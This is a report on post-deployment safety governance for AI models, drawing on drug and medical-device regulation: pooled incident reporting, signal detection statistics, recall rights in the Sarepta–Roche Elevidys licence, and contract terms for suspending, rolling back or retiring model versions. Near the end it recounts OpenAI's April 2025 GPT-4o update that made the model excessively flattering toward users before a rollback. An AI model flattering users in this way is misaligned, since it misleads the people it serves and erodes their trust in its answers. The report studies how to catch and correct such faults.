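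Companies may also worry that a report will be used against them. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies that report promptly and openly from punitive enforcement, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. The US system for voluntary aviation reports offers pilots similar protection. According to act legal, the European Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this would not prevent an injured patient from suing. Drug manufacturers must report without special protection, since the civil liability shield that Gailmard and colleagues list for the FDA's drug database covers only voluntary reports by healthcare providers. Protection may therefore matter more for persuading deployers to volunteer information than for making developers comply.

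Confidentiality is harder to protect when an engineer needs to see the text that caused a fault. Gailmard and colleagues propose anonymised summaries, but these may not be enough to reproduce the error. Instead of the real patient record, the notes company could send a fictional one that makes the tool produce the same wrong dose. This would protect the patient, but it would take some work, and the fictional record might not reproduce an error that depended on an unusual detail.

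It may also be hard to know whether the model caused the harm, especially when several companies hold the relevant information, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. That is a reason to report early, so that the companies can investigate together. Under Article 73, a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is already enough, and the first report can be incomplete. Reports alone won't show how common a fault is. As Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge, ten wrong doses in a thousand summaries indicate a far more common fault than ten in ten million, so whoever collects the reports also needs to know how much people use the model.

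## Finding rare harms by pooling reports from many deployers

Some faults are so rare that a single deployer will probably never see one. Drug companies have the same problem with rare side effects, so regulators collect reports from all of them in one database. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), 1,174 authorisation holders sent reports to the EU's database in 2025, and it covered nearly 17.9 million cases by the end of the year. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) knew of no public system in mainstream use that gathers people's reports about one AI system and analyses them together.

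### Why one deployer sees too little

Suppose a model causes a particular serious harm once in every 2 million conversations, and the notes company handles 200,000 conversations a month. It should expect 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.1 cases a month. The Poisson formula converts this average into the probability of seeing any given number of cases:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here λ is the expected number of cases, k is the number that actually occur, and e is about 2.718. The term k! means k multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1, and 0! equals 1. The formula suits events that have many chances to happen, a tiny probability each time, and no influence on one another.

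The notes company has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case in a month (1 − e^(−0.1)). It would need 30 months to expect three cases, the usual minimum number of reports for the drug method described below.

A hundred deployers of this size would together expect 10 cases a month. They would almost surely see at least three, since the chance of seeing fewer is e^(−10) × (1 + 10 + 50), or about 0.3%. But if they report only one case in ten, the expected number of reports falls to one a month. The chance of at least three reports is then 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 0.5), or about 8%, the same as if only ten deployers took part and reported every case.

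In practice, the cases of a fault may be concentrated in a few products, and then the formula no longer applies. If the harm occurs only in notes about methotrexate, a deployer that serves arthritis clinics might see most of the cases and find the fault alone. Pooling helps most when the cases are spread across many products, with only a few in each.

### Comparing one version with the others

A pool will also contain thousands of reports about other problems, so someone has to notice when one harm is unusually common. The standard method for drugs is *disproportionality analysis*, which compares a reaction's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe several versions of it. One of the simplest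 uses the *proportional reporting ratio*. Here it is with invented figures for model versions instead of drugs:

| | Reports of the harm | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version under study | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other versions | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |

The harm appears in 12 of the 400 reports about the version under study (3%) and 30 of the 6,000 reports about the others (0.5%), a ratio of 6. A common rule for drugs requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square rises as chance becomes a less likely explanation for the difference. Here it is about 32, so the result easily meets all three requirements.

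Analysts can calculate this ratio without knowing how much people use each version, but it can mislead them. Suppose people had 10 million conversations with the version under study and 25 million with the others. Both groups would have 1.2 reports of the harm per million conversations. The ratio would be 6 only because the version under study attracts far fewer complaints about everything else. A developer that fixed many minor annoyances could therefore appear to have introduced a new danger.

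The users may differ too. If hospitals adopt the newest version first, medical harms will make up a larger share of its reports even if it is no worse at medicine. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that a high ratio measures reporting, not risk, and that someone with clinical knowledge must read the cases before drawing conclusions about cause.

Most statistical alarms about drugs fail this kind of check. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. That year, the EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, of which the agency had validated 33 and national authorities 27. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a recommendation to change the product information. Published research often stops before this stage. According to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, nobody has verified the vast majority of signals from disproportionality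 analysis. A pool of AI reports would therefore need people to investigate alarms as well as software to raise them.

### What distorts the counts

Duplicate reports can create a false alarm. Suppose a clinic, the notes company and AWS each report the same cases, so the 12 reports in the example describe only four patients. Without the eight duplicates, the harm makes up 4 of 392 reports, and the ratio falls from 6 to about 2. Chi-square falls to about 1, well below the threshold.

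Publicity can create a false alarm by encouraging people to report a harm they have read about, but it can also hide a real harm. If users send 2,000 complaints about the tone of the version under study, the harm makes up 12 of 2,400 reports, or 0.5%, and the ratio drops to 1. The harm is as common as before, but the method no longer detects it. Surges like this happen. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), people posted about 700 times a day on that Reddit forum in the week around OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, compared with an average of 125 over three years.

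Public complaints can work well for exposing some faults. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then reversed it about a week later after users complained on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem seemed to affect everyone and gave users funny or alarming examples to post. Reports of a wrong dose in a few patients' summaries are unlikely to spread that way.

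A developer can also release a new version before enough reports come in. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Fable model for 70 days. If the hundred deployers all used it for that time and reported one case in ten, they would file 2.3 reports on average and have about a 40% chance of filing at least three. Adding reports from the 83 days of Fable 5 would raise the chance to about 88%, but only if both versions had the fault.

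Different companies hold the data needed to correct each problem:

| Problem | Who holds the useful data | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting | Deployer and its customers | Check a random sample of outputs and see how many of the errors anyone had reported |
| Duplicates | Deployer, and whichever company served the request | Attach one case number and the request's identifier to every report |
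| Publicity | Pooling party for report dates, developer for release dates | Compare reports before and after the news, and repeat the analysis without the publicised complaint |
| No count of total use | Developer, host, or a deployer that runs open weights | Supply monthly totals for each version |
| Changing versions | Developer for what changed, deployer for which version it used | Combine reports from versions that share the suspected fault |

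The check for under-reporting works only for fairly common errors. If the notes company's sample suggested 50 wrong doses a month and clinics had reported five, it could estimate that clinics report one in ten. No sample the company could afford to review would contain a harm that occurs once in 2 million conversations. It would have to assume that people report such a harm about as often as similar errors, though they may well report serious harms more often.

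### Reports about AI medical devices

The FDA already pools reports about medical devices that use AI, but with poor results. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched the agency's records of AI devices with its database of adverse event reports for 2010 to 2023. They found only 943 reports for 823 devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of those reports, or 63%. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are dangerous, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

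Many reports lacked basic facts. None recorded where the event happened. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with about 13%. Without a date, an investigator may not be able to tell which version of the software was running.

The categories were unreliable as well. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither attributed the death to the device. Another recorded an injury after a heart scan analysis gave a false negative, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst, not the software. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the right people. The number of reports was a poor guide to the danger, and the database had no usage totals to compare it with.

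Babic and colleagues also describe a fault that individual reports would not reveal. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 have it. The device greatly overstates the risk, but a doctor with one healthy patient has no reason to complain, because the prediction allowed a 20% chance of that result. Only someone who compares the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group would notice. Pooled complaints about the notes tool likewise cannot replace checks on its ordinary output.

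Other counts suggest that under-reporting is severe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had at least one reported adverse event, and that manufacturers had recalled 5.8%. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* lists 244 stand-alone AI devices with no reports. The consultancy argues that doctors see these products make mistakes but do not report them. This is plausible, since even a good cancer detector misses some cancers, but the count is not enough to tell how many reports are missing. Hardian Health suggests adding a button to each product that lets users report a problem with one click.

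A similar approach has worked for tools much like the notes tool. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses comments from clinicians who used AI to write notes of their appointments. The clinicians could comment on a particular note inside the app, and researchers grouped the comments by topic. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% were about wrong or incomplete medication names, doses or instructions. One complaint was that the tool gave too little detail on how to taper a drug. Because the percentage is a share of comments, it does not measure how often the tool made such errors, but the tool's developer can use it to decide where to look for problems.

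### Finding which patients a fault affects

A fault can be rare overall but common in one group of people. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) look for such groups by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of all users. For example, if children are the subject of 10% of the notes tool's summaries but 25% of the reports of wrong doses, they are over-represented in the reports by a factor of 2.5.

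Clinics may be more likely to report an error if it affects a child, so the method assumes a limit on this difference. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as average, its risk is at least β ÷ b times the average. For example, if β is 2.5 for children and clinics report wrong doses for children at most 1.5 times as readily as average, the children's risk is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.7, times the average. Nobody can tell from the reports alone whether 1.5 is the right limit.

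The calculation can run again after every new report. Checking many groups repeatedly would normally produce false alarms, so Dai and colleagues raise the standard of evidence to account for the number of groups and the repeated checks. They tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. When they required a group to be over-represented by a factor of two, their three tests identified men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have raised the alarm between February 22 and March 28, 2021. However, they ran the tests in hindsight and already knew to look for myocarditis.

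Smaller differences took far more reports to find. In a simulation based on mortgage refusals at three large US lenders, Dai and colleagues compared 115 groups by sex, race and age. They assumed that applicants with healthy finances were most likely to report a refusal. The test they favoured needed about 640 reports on average to flag a group as over-represented by at least a factor of 1.2. When they raised the required factor to 1.8, it needed more than 16,000, which a model version that lasts 70 days may never receive.

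The vaccine analysis was possible because the US government publishes vaccination figures by age and sex. For the notes tool, the hospitals and the notes company would have to work out what share of the summaries were about children. Neither AWS nor Anthropic would normally have that figure.

### What the pooling party needs

Whoever pools the reports first needs shared definitions, so that "wrong dose" means the same thing in every deployer's reports. Medical device regulators share a list of problem codes, but only one of its 27 top-level categories is specifically for software, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. A list for AI models would have to separate omissions, invented facts, dangerous advice and unauthorised actions. It should also record the harm separately from its suspected cause, which would have avoided some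 of the confusion in the FDA's database.

Each report also needs the exact model version, the active safeguards, and the version of the deployer's product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so an analyst could combine their reports to look for a fault in the model, but should separate them to look for a fault in the safeguards. If the notes company changed its instructions the day before the errors began, an analyst could use the product's version number to identify that change.

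Finally, the pooling party needs usage totals for each version, ideally broken down by broad type of use. AWS could count requests on Bedrock and send Anthropic the totals without sharing any prompts, regardless of who keeps the retained records. Deployers may not want competitors to know how much business they do, but the pooling party could publish only combined figures. In the earlier example, the pooling party could use these totals to see that the version under study had no higher rate of reported harm than the others.

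The developer is an obvious candidate to run the pool. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, Dai and colleagues note that an organisation that operates an AI system knows when it changed the system, can gather more data and can correct the fault. But it can ignore what it finds. An outside body could put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but would know little beyond what the reports contained. Sending the same reports and totals to both the developer and an outside body would reduce each of these weaknesses, whether deployers report under a legal duty or a contract.

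Whoever runs the pool also has to analyse the reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concentrates on resolving individual complaints, forwarding each to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from such analysis. Anthropic could resolve a hundred deployers' support requests one at a time and still miss a fault they had in common.

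## Who can recall a drug that two companies sell

When safety reports reveal a serious danger, someone has to decide whether to stop supplying the medicine. Two companies that sell it in different countries may interpret the same reports differently, or their regulators may. Their licensing agreement therefore has to specify in advance who can stop sales, and where.

### Four ways to stop a medicine

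A *batch recall* removes particular units, such as vials contaminated at the factory, and leaves the rest on sale. A *pause in shipments* stops new supplies but leaves delivered stock where it is. If a regulator *suspends an authorisation*, the company cannot sell the medicine until the regulator lifts the suspension. In a *permanent withdrawal*, the regulator revokes the authorisation or the company gives it up, and sales end.

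| Measure | Who can decide in the US | Who can decide in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch recall | The company, or the FDA for some kinds of product | The company or a national authority |
| Pause in shipments | The company | The company, or a national authority that prohibits supply |
| Suspension of an authorisation | The FDA for biologics, the health secretary for other drugs | A national authority or the European Commission, depending on which granted it |
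| Permanent withdrawal | The company, or the FDA after offering a hearing | The company, or the authority that granted the authorisation |

American rules use some of these words in a narrower sense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers unlawful and would take legal action against. A correction can mean relabelling the product or monitoring patients, without removing it. FDA guidance uses "market withdrawal" for cases that involve a minor violation or none at all, such as routine stock rotation. Under the same regulations, if complaints or adverse reactions suggest that the product is deficient, a firm should consult the FDA before treating its action as a market withdrawal.

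### What regulators can order

The FDA can ask a company to recall any drug, but it cannot order a recall of most drugs. The agency confirmed this to Brennan (2017) for *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA’s Arsenal*. At the time, it could order recalls of infant formula, medical devices, tissue products and biologics (medicines made from living material), according to *House proposes bill to give FDA mandatory drug recall authority* in Becker's Hospital Review. Congress added controlled substances, such as opioids, in 2018.

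*FDA Official Laments to Congress*, by the advocacy group Coalition for a Prosperous America, describes a later hearing about contaminated eye drops from India. A congressman could not understand why the FDA had no power to order a recall, and the head of its drug centre confirmed that it had none. A House bill from March 2026 would extend the FDA's recall power over controlled substances to all drugs. Congress Docket's *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to a House committee on March 18.

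The FDA can also pressure a company by warning the public, asking a court to let it seize the product, or beginning to withdraw approval. A company that agrees to a "voluntary" recall may therefore have little choice.

EU regulators have broader powers. Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, requires authorities to suspend, revoke or change an authorisation if the medicine is harmful, does not work, has risks that outweigh its benefits, or does not contain what it should. Article 117 requires them to ban supply and take the medicine off the market on similar grounds, or if the authorisation holder has not carried out the required quality controls. They can limit the ban to the affected batches.

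For medicines with a single EU-wide authorisation, the European Commission decides under Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004, with advice from the EMA. In an emergency, one country can suspend use on its own territory first, but must explain its reasons to the Commission and the EMA by the next working day.

Article 123 of the directive also requires a holder to tell EU authorities if it stops selling a medicine outside the EU on such grounds. The wording covers the holder's own actions, so if a licensing partner made the decision, EU authorities might depend on the contract between the two companies to learn of it promptly.

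### The recall clause in one licence

In December 2019 Roche bought the rights to sell a gene therapy outside the United States from its American developer, Sarepta. Roche (2019) put the initial payment at $750 million in cash and $400 million in shares. The therapy, later named Elevidys, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys boys' muscles. The published copy of Sarepta's *License, Collaboration, and Option Agreement* (2019) has many commercial terms blacked out, but the recall clause is readable.

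The contract names one "regulatory responsible party" in each territory, which for the approved product is Sarepta in the US and Roche elsewhere. Suppose Japan's regulator writes to Roche on a Friday, threatening to take Elevidys off the market. Roche must tell Sarepta immediately, and within two business days at the latest, which normally means by Tuesday. The partners then try to discuss the matter, but this must not delay any action Roche reasonably believes it should take.

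Sarepta may propose a recall in Japan, but Roche decides whether to start one, how far it should go and whether it is temporary. Roche also carries out the recall. Most other disagreements go to a joint committee, where both companies must agree, and then to senior executives, but recall decisions do not.

Sarepta supplies the product, so it may discover a manufacturing fault before Roche does. If Sarepta warns Roche of a fault that could justify a recall, Roche must assess the warning and start a recall "as appropriate". To do that, Roche would need to know which batches were affected and where they went. Those details belong in the quality agreement, which the contract requires alongside the commercial supply agreement.

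Who pays for a recall depends on fault. If a recall in Japan resulted entirely from a breach of contract by Sarepta or its contract manufacturer, Sarepta would pay. If the product met every specification but turned out to have a dangerous side effect, Roche would pay. Roche therefore pays for many of its own safety decisions, which gives it some reason to hesitate before recalling a product.

The two-day limit covers only threats to sales in Roche's territory. If the FDA threatens sales in the US, a different clause requires Sarepta to send Roche copies of important letters and summaries of important conversations "reasonably promptly". The contract sets a limit of ten business days for correspondence with the EMA, but none for the FDA. This is a weakness, because a partner abroad needs to hear quickly about trouble with the regulator in the developer's home market.

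### Elevidys in 2025

Two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. The companies reported the first death in March 2025 and the second in June. BioPharma Dive reports that doctors set the dose by weight, so older and heavier patients receive more, and that some specialists suspect this raises the risk to the liver. Both companies stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. Sarepta called its measure a pause, whereas Roche (2025) discontinued commercial treatment of these patients and paused it in trials.

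A third death became public in July. A 51-year-old man with a different muscular dystrophy had died of liver failure after receiving another Sarepta gene therapy in a trial. That therapy used the same modified virus as Elevidys to carry genes into the body. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all Elevidys shipments immediately, and announced that the company had refused.

Sarepta was willing to keep the pause for patients who could not walk, but not to extend it to those who could. Sarepta (2025) argued that there was no new safety signal in patients who could walk, and that the third patient had received a different product, at a different dose, made by a different process. It called the FDA's request "informal" and had first heard of it through the media.

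The figures gave Sarepta's position some support. Roche counted about 760 treated patients who could walk, none of whom had died because of the treatment. Sarepta's total of nearly 1,000 patients implied that roughly 200 could not walk, and two deaths among them gave a rate of about 1%. If patients who could walk had faced the same risk, the chance of no deaths among 760 would have been 0.99⁷⁶⁰, or about 0.05%. But if their risk had been one in 500, the chance of no deaths would still have been 22%. The FDA could therefore reasonably want to investigate further, even though Sarepta had reason to think that patients who could walk faced a lower risk.

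Three days later, Sarepta gave in, but it did not concede that the therapy was unsafe for patients who could walk (Sarepta, 2025). Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said the company needed a productive relationship with the FDA, which was reviewing a new label for Elevidys. Because Elevidys is a biologic, the FDA also had unusual powers to order a recall of any batch it found to be an imminent or substantial hazard, and to suspend the licence if it found a danger to health.

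Roche then made its own decisions, country by country:

| Date in 2025 | Sarepta, in the US | Roche, in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| June | Pauses supply for patients who cannot walk | Ends commercial treatment of patients who cannot walk |
| July 18 | Refuses to stop all shipments | Continues supply for patients who can walk |
| July 22 | Pauses all shipments from close of business | Moves to pause new orders in countries that rely on the FDA's approval, but not in Brazil or Japan |
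| July 28–29 | Prepares to resume shipments for patients who can walk | Has halted orders everywhere and is ready to resume for patients who can walk |

Roche distinguished between countries by how their regulators had approved Elevidys. Some had approved it because the FDA had, so the FDA's doubts weakened the basis for their approvals, while Brazil and Japan had reached their own decisions. Roche also paused supply to countries where doctors could obtain the therapy only for named patients, according to Roche (2025).

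Regulators soon overtook this plan. TipRanks' *Brazil suspends sales of Sarepta’s Elevidys after deaths* reports that Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, suspended the drug's sale, import and use until it had an explanation for the American deaths. Blum (2025), writing for Roche, said the company had halted orders and shipments in all its territories after talks with health authorities that did not rely on the FDA. By then the FDA had recommended lifting the US pause for patients who could walk, so Sarepta was about to resume while Roche had stopped completely.

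An eight-year-old boy in Brazil, part of Roche's territory, had also died after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta reported the death to the FDA on June 18, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA launches probe into new Elevidys death*. News of the death had therefore passed from one partner's territory to the other's regulator, as a safety data exchange agreement is meant to ensure. The FDA did not announce an investigation until about five weeks later, and it quickly concluded that the treatment had not caused the death. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* points out that the agency's announcement did not address the three deaths that had led to its original request.

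Later outcomes also differed by territory. In November 2025 the FDA approved a label that limits Elevidys to patients who can walk and carries the agency's most prominent warning, about fatal liver failure. The agency also required a study of about 200 patients. The EMA recommended refusing authorisation on July 24, 2025, so the EU never had an authorisation to suspend. Brazil cancelled its registration in August 2026 at the company's request. Roche continues to sell the therapy elsewhere, and Sarepta (2026) reported higher manufacturing revenue that spring because it was delivering more to Roche.

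Sarepta and Roche had access to the same safety data and publicly agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks for patients who could walk. The main difference in July was what their regulators wanted. The case is therefore good evidence that partners can stop and restart by territory, but weak evidence about what happens when partners disagree. Separate decisions also had drawbacks. Blum acknowledged that the news might have confused families, and after starting its own pause, Roche was still trying to understand the FDA's reasons for the request.

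### When partners stop together

The American company Biogen Idec and the Irish company Elan took a different approach with Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis. In February 2005, about three months after the FDA approved it, they jointly suspended sales and stopped giving it to patients in trials. Two trial patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection, and one had died. When the companies re-examined trial patients, they found a third case, which doctors had mistaken for a brain tumour. Tysabri returned to the US market in 2006 under a programme that restricted who could prescribe and receive it.

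A joint decision was easier for Tysabri because only the US had approved it, so the partners had one main regulator to satisfy and neither had a separate market where it could keep selling the drug. The infection was also a new and unexplained danger that might have affected any patient, whereas both Elevidys deaths from liver failure were in a group that the companies could identify and exclude.

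### Rules that could carry over to AI

*Either partner may stop sales in its own territory.* Under the Elevidys contract, Roche did not need Sarepta's consent to halt sales in Japan. For AI, the same rule would let the notes company switch off its tool without waiting for Anthropic to agree that the model was at fault. But Sarepta supplies the product, so it could also stop Roche's sales by not delivering. The recall clause does not cover that, and whether Sarepta would be in breach would depend mainly on the supply agreement. A similar contract for AI should state when the developer may cut off supply to everyone, because the developer often has that power too.

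*Neither partner may restart the other's sales.* The contract gives each company sole control of sales in its own territory, so the FDA's reversal allowed Sarepta to resume sales but did not oblige Roche to. Roche still had to work with health authorities abroad. The rule prevents a more risk-tolerant partner from overruling a more cautious one. It also means that patients in one country may wait longer for a treatment available in another, and the delay matters because the disease destroys muscle every day.

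The contract only partly supports the claim that safety overrides the commercial terms. Neither company can use its final say in a dispute to make the other break a regulator's requirements. But Roche must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to sell Elevidys where the drug is approved, and Sarepta could end the contract over a serious failure to do so. The definition of those efforts includes safety as a factor, so a justified recall would probably not count as a failure.

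The recall clause protects a pause in new orders less clearly, because it covers a "recall, withdrawal, or field alert" and a company that stops accepting orders has not necessarily done any of these. An AI contract could avoid this uncertainty by naming pauses and stating that a company that pauses in good faith for safety reasons does not breach its sales targets or minimum-spending commitments.

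## Who can withdraw or roll back a model

Whoever runs an AI model can change how it behaves while people are using it, for one customer or for everyone. The developer and its deployment partners therefore have milder options than withdrawing the model, and they need to agree on who may use each one.

### Five actions, from mildest to strongest

According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a developer whose model proves dangerous after release can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict features, ban some uses or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues meant developers to combine these measures to suit the danger. The table orders similar actions by how much they disrupt, and adds a return to an earlier version, which the paper treats mainly as a fallback for customers. The speeds in the table are estimates, except for two taken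 from real cases.

| Action | Developer serves the model | Host serves it, as on Bedrock | Deployer runs open weights | Speed | Who bears the interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a safety classifier | Developer | Host, perhaps with an update from the developer | Deployer | Hours, or days if the classifier needs retraining | Users whose harmless requests it blocks |
| Restrict a feature | Developer, or deployer for its own product | Host, or deployer for its own product | Deployer | Hours | Products that need the feature |
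| Suspend one customer | Developer | Host | Nobody, unless the customer rents its machines | Minutes | That customer and its users |
| Return to an earlier version | Developer for everyone, or deployer for its own product | Host for everyone, or deployer for its own product | Deployer, if it kept the old copy | About a day for GPT-4o in 2025 | Products built around the new version |
| Withdraw the model everywhere | Developer | Host, at the developer's request or by its own decision | Nobody | About five hours for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Every deployer and its users |

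A stricter safety classifier would not help with the notes tool that turned a weekly methotrexate dose into a daily one, because it does not look for wrong doses. The notes company could stop the tool from summarising medication lists and leave doctors to read that part of the record themselves. It could also go back to Fable 5.1, if its tests showed that this version copies doses correctly. The company could take either step without anyone's agreement, but it would protect only its own customers. Other companies' tools could keep making the same error until Anthropic or AWS acted.

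Even the mildest action does some harm. If the notes company sends 200,000 requests a month, and a stricter classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests rather than 0.1%, doctors lose 1,000 summaries a month instead of 200. The doctors will complain to the notes company, which did not make the change and may not know about it.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a complete shutdown could break customers' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They recommend that developers and deployers agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A developer could also keep a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when others lose it. In one of their scenarios, a developer limits prompts per hour for everyone except customers such as emergency services. In another, it cuts off even the listed customers because attackers could break into their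 accounts and use the model through them, so a hospital on the list would still need a fallback.

Developers may also become less willing to withdraw a model as more businesses come to depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products can have relied on either so soon after release.

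Rules for who can stop an AI model could draw on other industries. Toyota lets any worker on the production line stop it by pulling a cord. Restarting can take much more agreement. When AstraZeneca paused a COVID-19 vaccine trial because a participant fell ill, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue. A similar arrangement for AI would let each company stop the part it runs without asking the others, but allow a restart only with evidence that the fault had been fixed. This would suit a tool that doctors use for notes, because pausing it needlessly would waste some of their time, while delaying a necessary pause could kill a patient. It would suit a hospital's emergency dispatch system less well, since stopping that system can also be dangerous.

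### What the contracts allow

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that:

- there is a risk to its services, or someone is attacking them
- the customer or its users are breaking the law or Anthropic's rules
- the law prohibits it from providing the service, or providing it would cost materially more

Anthropic may also suspend a customer's access if one of its own suppliers cuts off something it needs. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but it sets no minimum notice period and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

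The terms do not list dangerous mistakes by the model as a reason for suspension. A series of wrong doses might count as "a risk to" the services, but that phrase fits a security problem better. A contract based on the drug model would name serious harm to users or patients as a reason, so the developer could act without stretching another clause.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, since replaced, protected customers somewhat better. OpenAI could suspend access if the law required it, if the customer broke the agreement, or to prevent or end a security emergency. In an emergency, it had to make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. If a single user caused the problem, OpenAI could ask the customer to remove that user and step in only if the customer failed to do so promptly. With a clause like this, the notes company might be able to remove one doctor's account before every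 hospital lost the tool.

A suspension can also be a mistake. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 Claude accounts, whose representative complained publicly that the only way to appeal was through a Google Form. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, Anthropic later restored access, and the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, probably from an automated system. Under the current terms, the company could not recover from Anthropic any losses the suspension caused.

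Neither contract gives a deployer the right to demand a rollback or refuse an update. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI had to tell the customer, who then had five business days to decide whether to leave. A customer who left had to give 30 days' notice. Leaving is a poor remedy for a notes company that wants last month's model back, which in practice it can get only if the developer or host still offers it.

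### Staying on an old version

Large developers usually do keep old versions available for a while. This makes version pinning possible, and a hospital that has tested the notes tool on one version can go on using that version. The public policies differ in how much warning a deployer gets before the version disappears:

| Company | Minimum notice before retirement | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | None stated in its retirement policy |
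| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| AWS, for models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives June 9, 2027, as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5. A hospital that validated the tool on Fable 5 in July 2026 therefore does not have to switch to each new version. However, Anthropic gave only 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on November 23, 2026, that the model's last day would be January 22, 2027. With the same notice, a hospital that needs three months to validate a replacement would have to begin before the announcement.

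OpenAI allows more time, but it does not always give the full six months. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down two dated versions of GPT-4o three months later, on January 14, 2027. It gives no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI may provide some customers with dedicated capacity after a shutdown date if they arrange it with its sales team.

AWS sets the retirement dates for models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, these may differ from the developer's dates, and AWS does not move customers to a new version automatically. Once a version is due for retirement, a customer who has not used it for 15 days may lose access. If the notes company moved to Fable 5.2 and found the dosing fault three weeks later, it might be unable to return to an older version that was already due for retirement. It could avoid this by continuing to send the old version a few test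 requests. Models launched on Bedrock before September 7 come under an older policy, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which keeps each one available for at least 12 months.

Pinning also keeps faulty versions in use. In the earlier example of a rare harm, a hundred deployers of equal size together expected 10 cases a month. Suppose the developer fixes the fault in a new version, but 30 deployers stay on the old one. Those 30 would still expect three cases a month, or about six during a 60-day notice period and 18 during a six-month one. A longer notice period gives deployers more time to test, but the people harmed in the meantime may not know a fix exists.

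The notice period should depend on why a developer is retiring a version. OpenAI's policy has a safety exception, which AWS also applies to GPT-6.1 Sol, so the two companies can retire a dangerous version on the same schedule. AWS's general policy has no similar exception for other developers' models, though its private contracts may. Without such an exception, a version that Anthropic had retired for safety reasons could remain in use on Bedrock.

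A developer can sometimes protect customers pinned to a model version by changing a classifier without changing the model. This blocks a jailbreak quickly, but the product may then need retesting. The deployer therefore needs notice of changes to safeguards too, even if notice of an urgent change comes only on the same day.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how several of these actions can work together. By OpenAI's account, it began releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured flattery.

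The problem was obvious by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began rolling all users back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new faults. The prompt change reduced the harm while the rollback, a slower but more reliable fix, was under way.

OpenAI could move this fast because it was both developer and deployer. It saw the complaints, ran the model and had the old version ready, so it did not have to persuade another company. If the notes company had found a similar fault in a model it used through Bedrock, it would have had to convince AWS or Anthropic that the model was to blame before anyone rolled it back for other customers.

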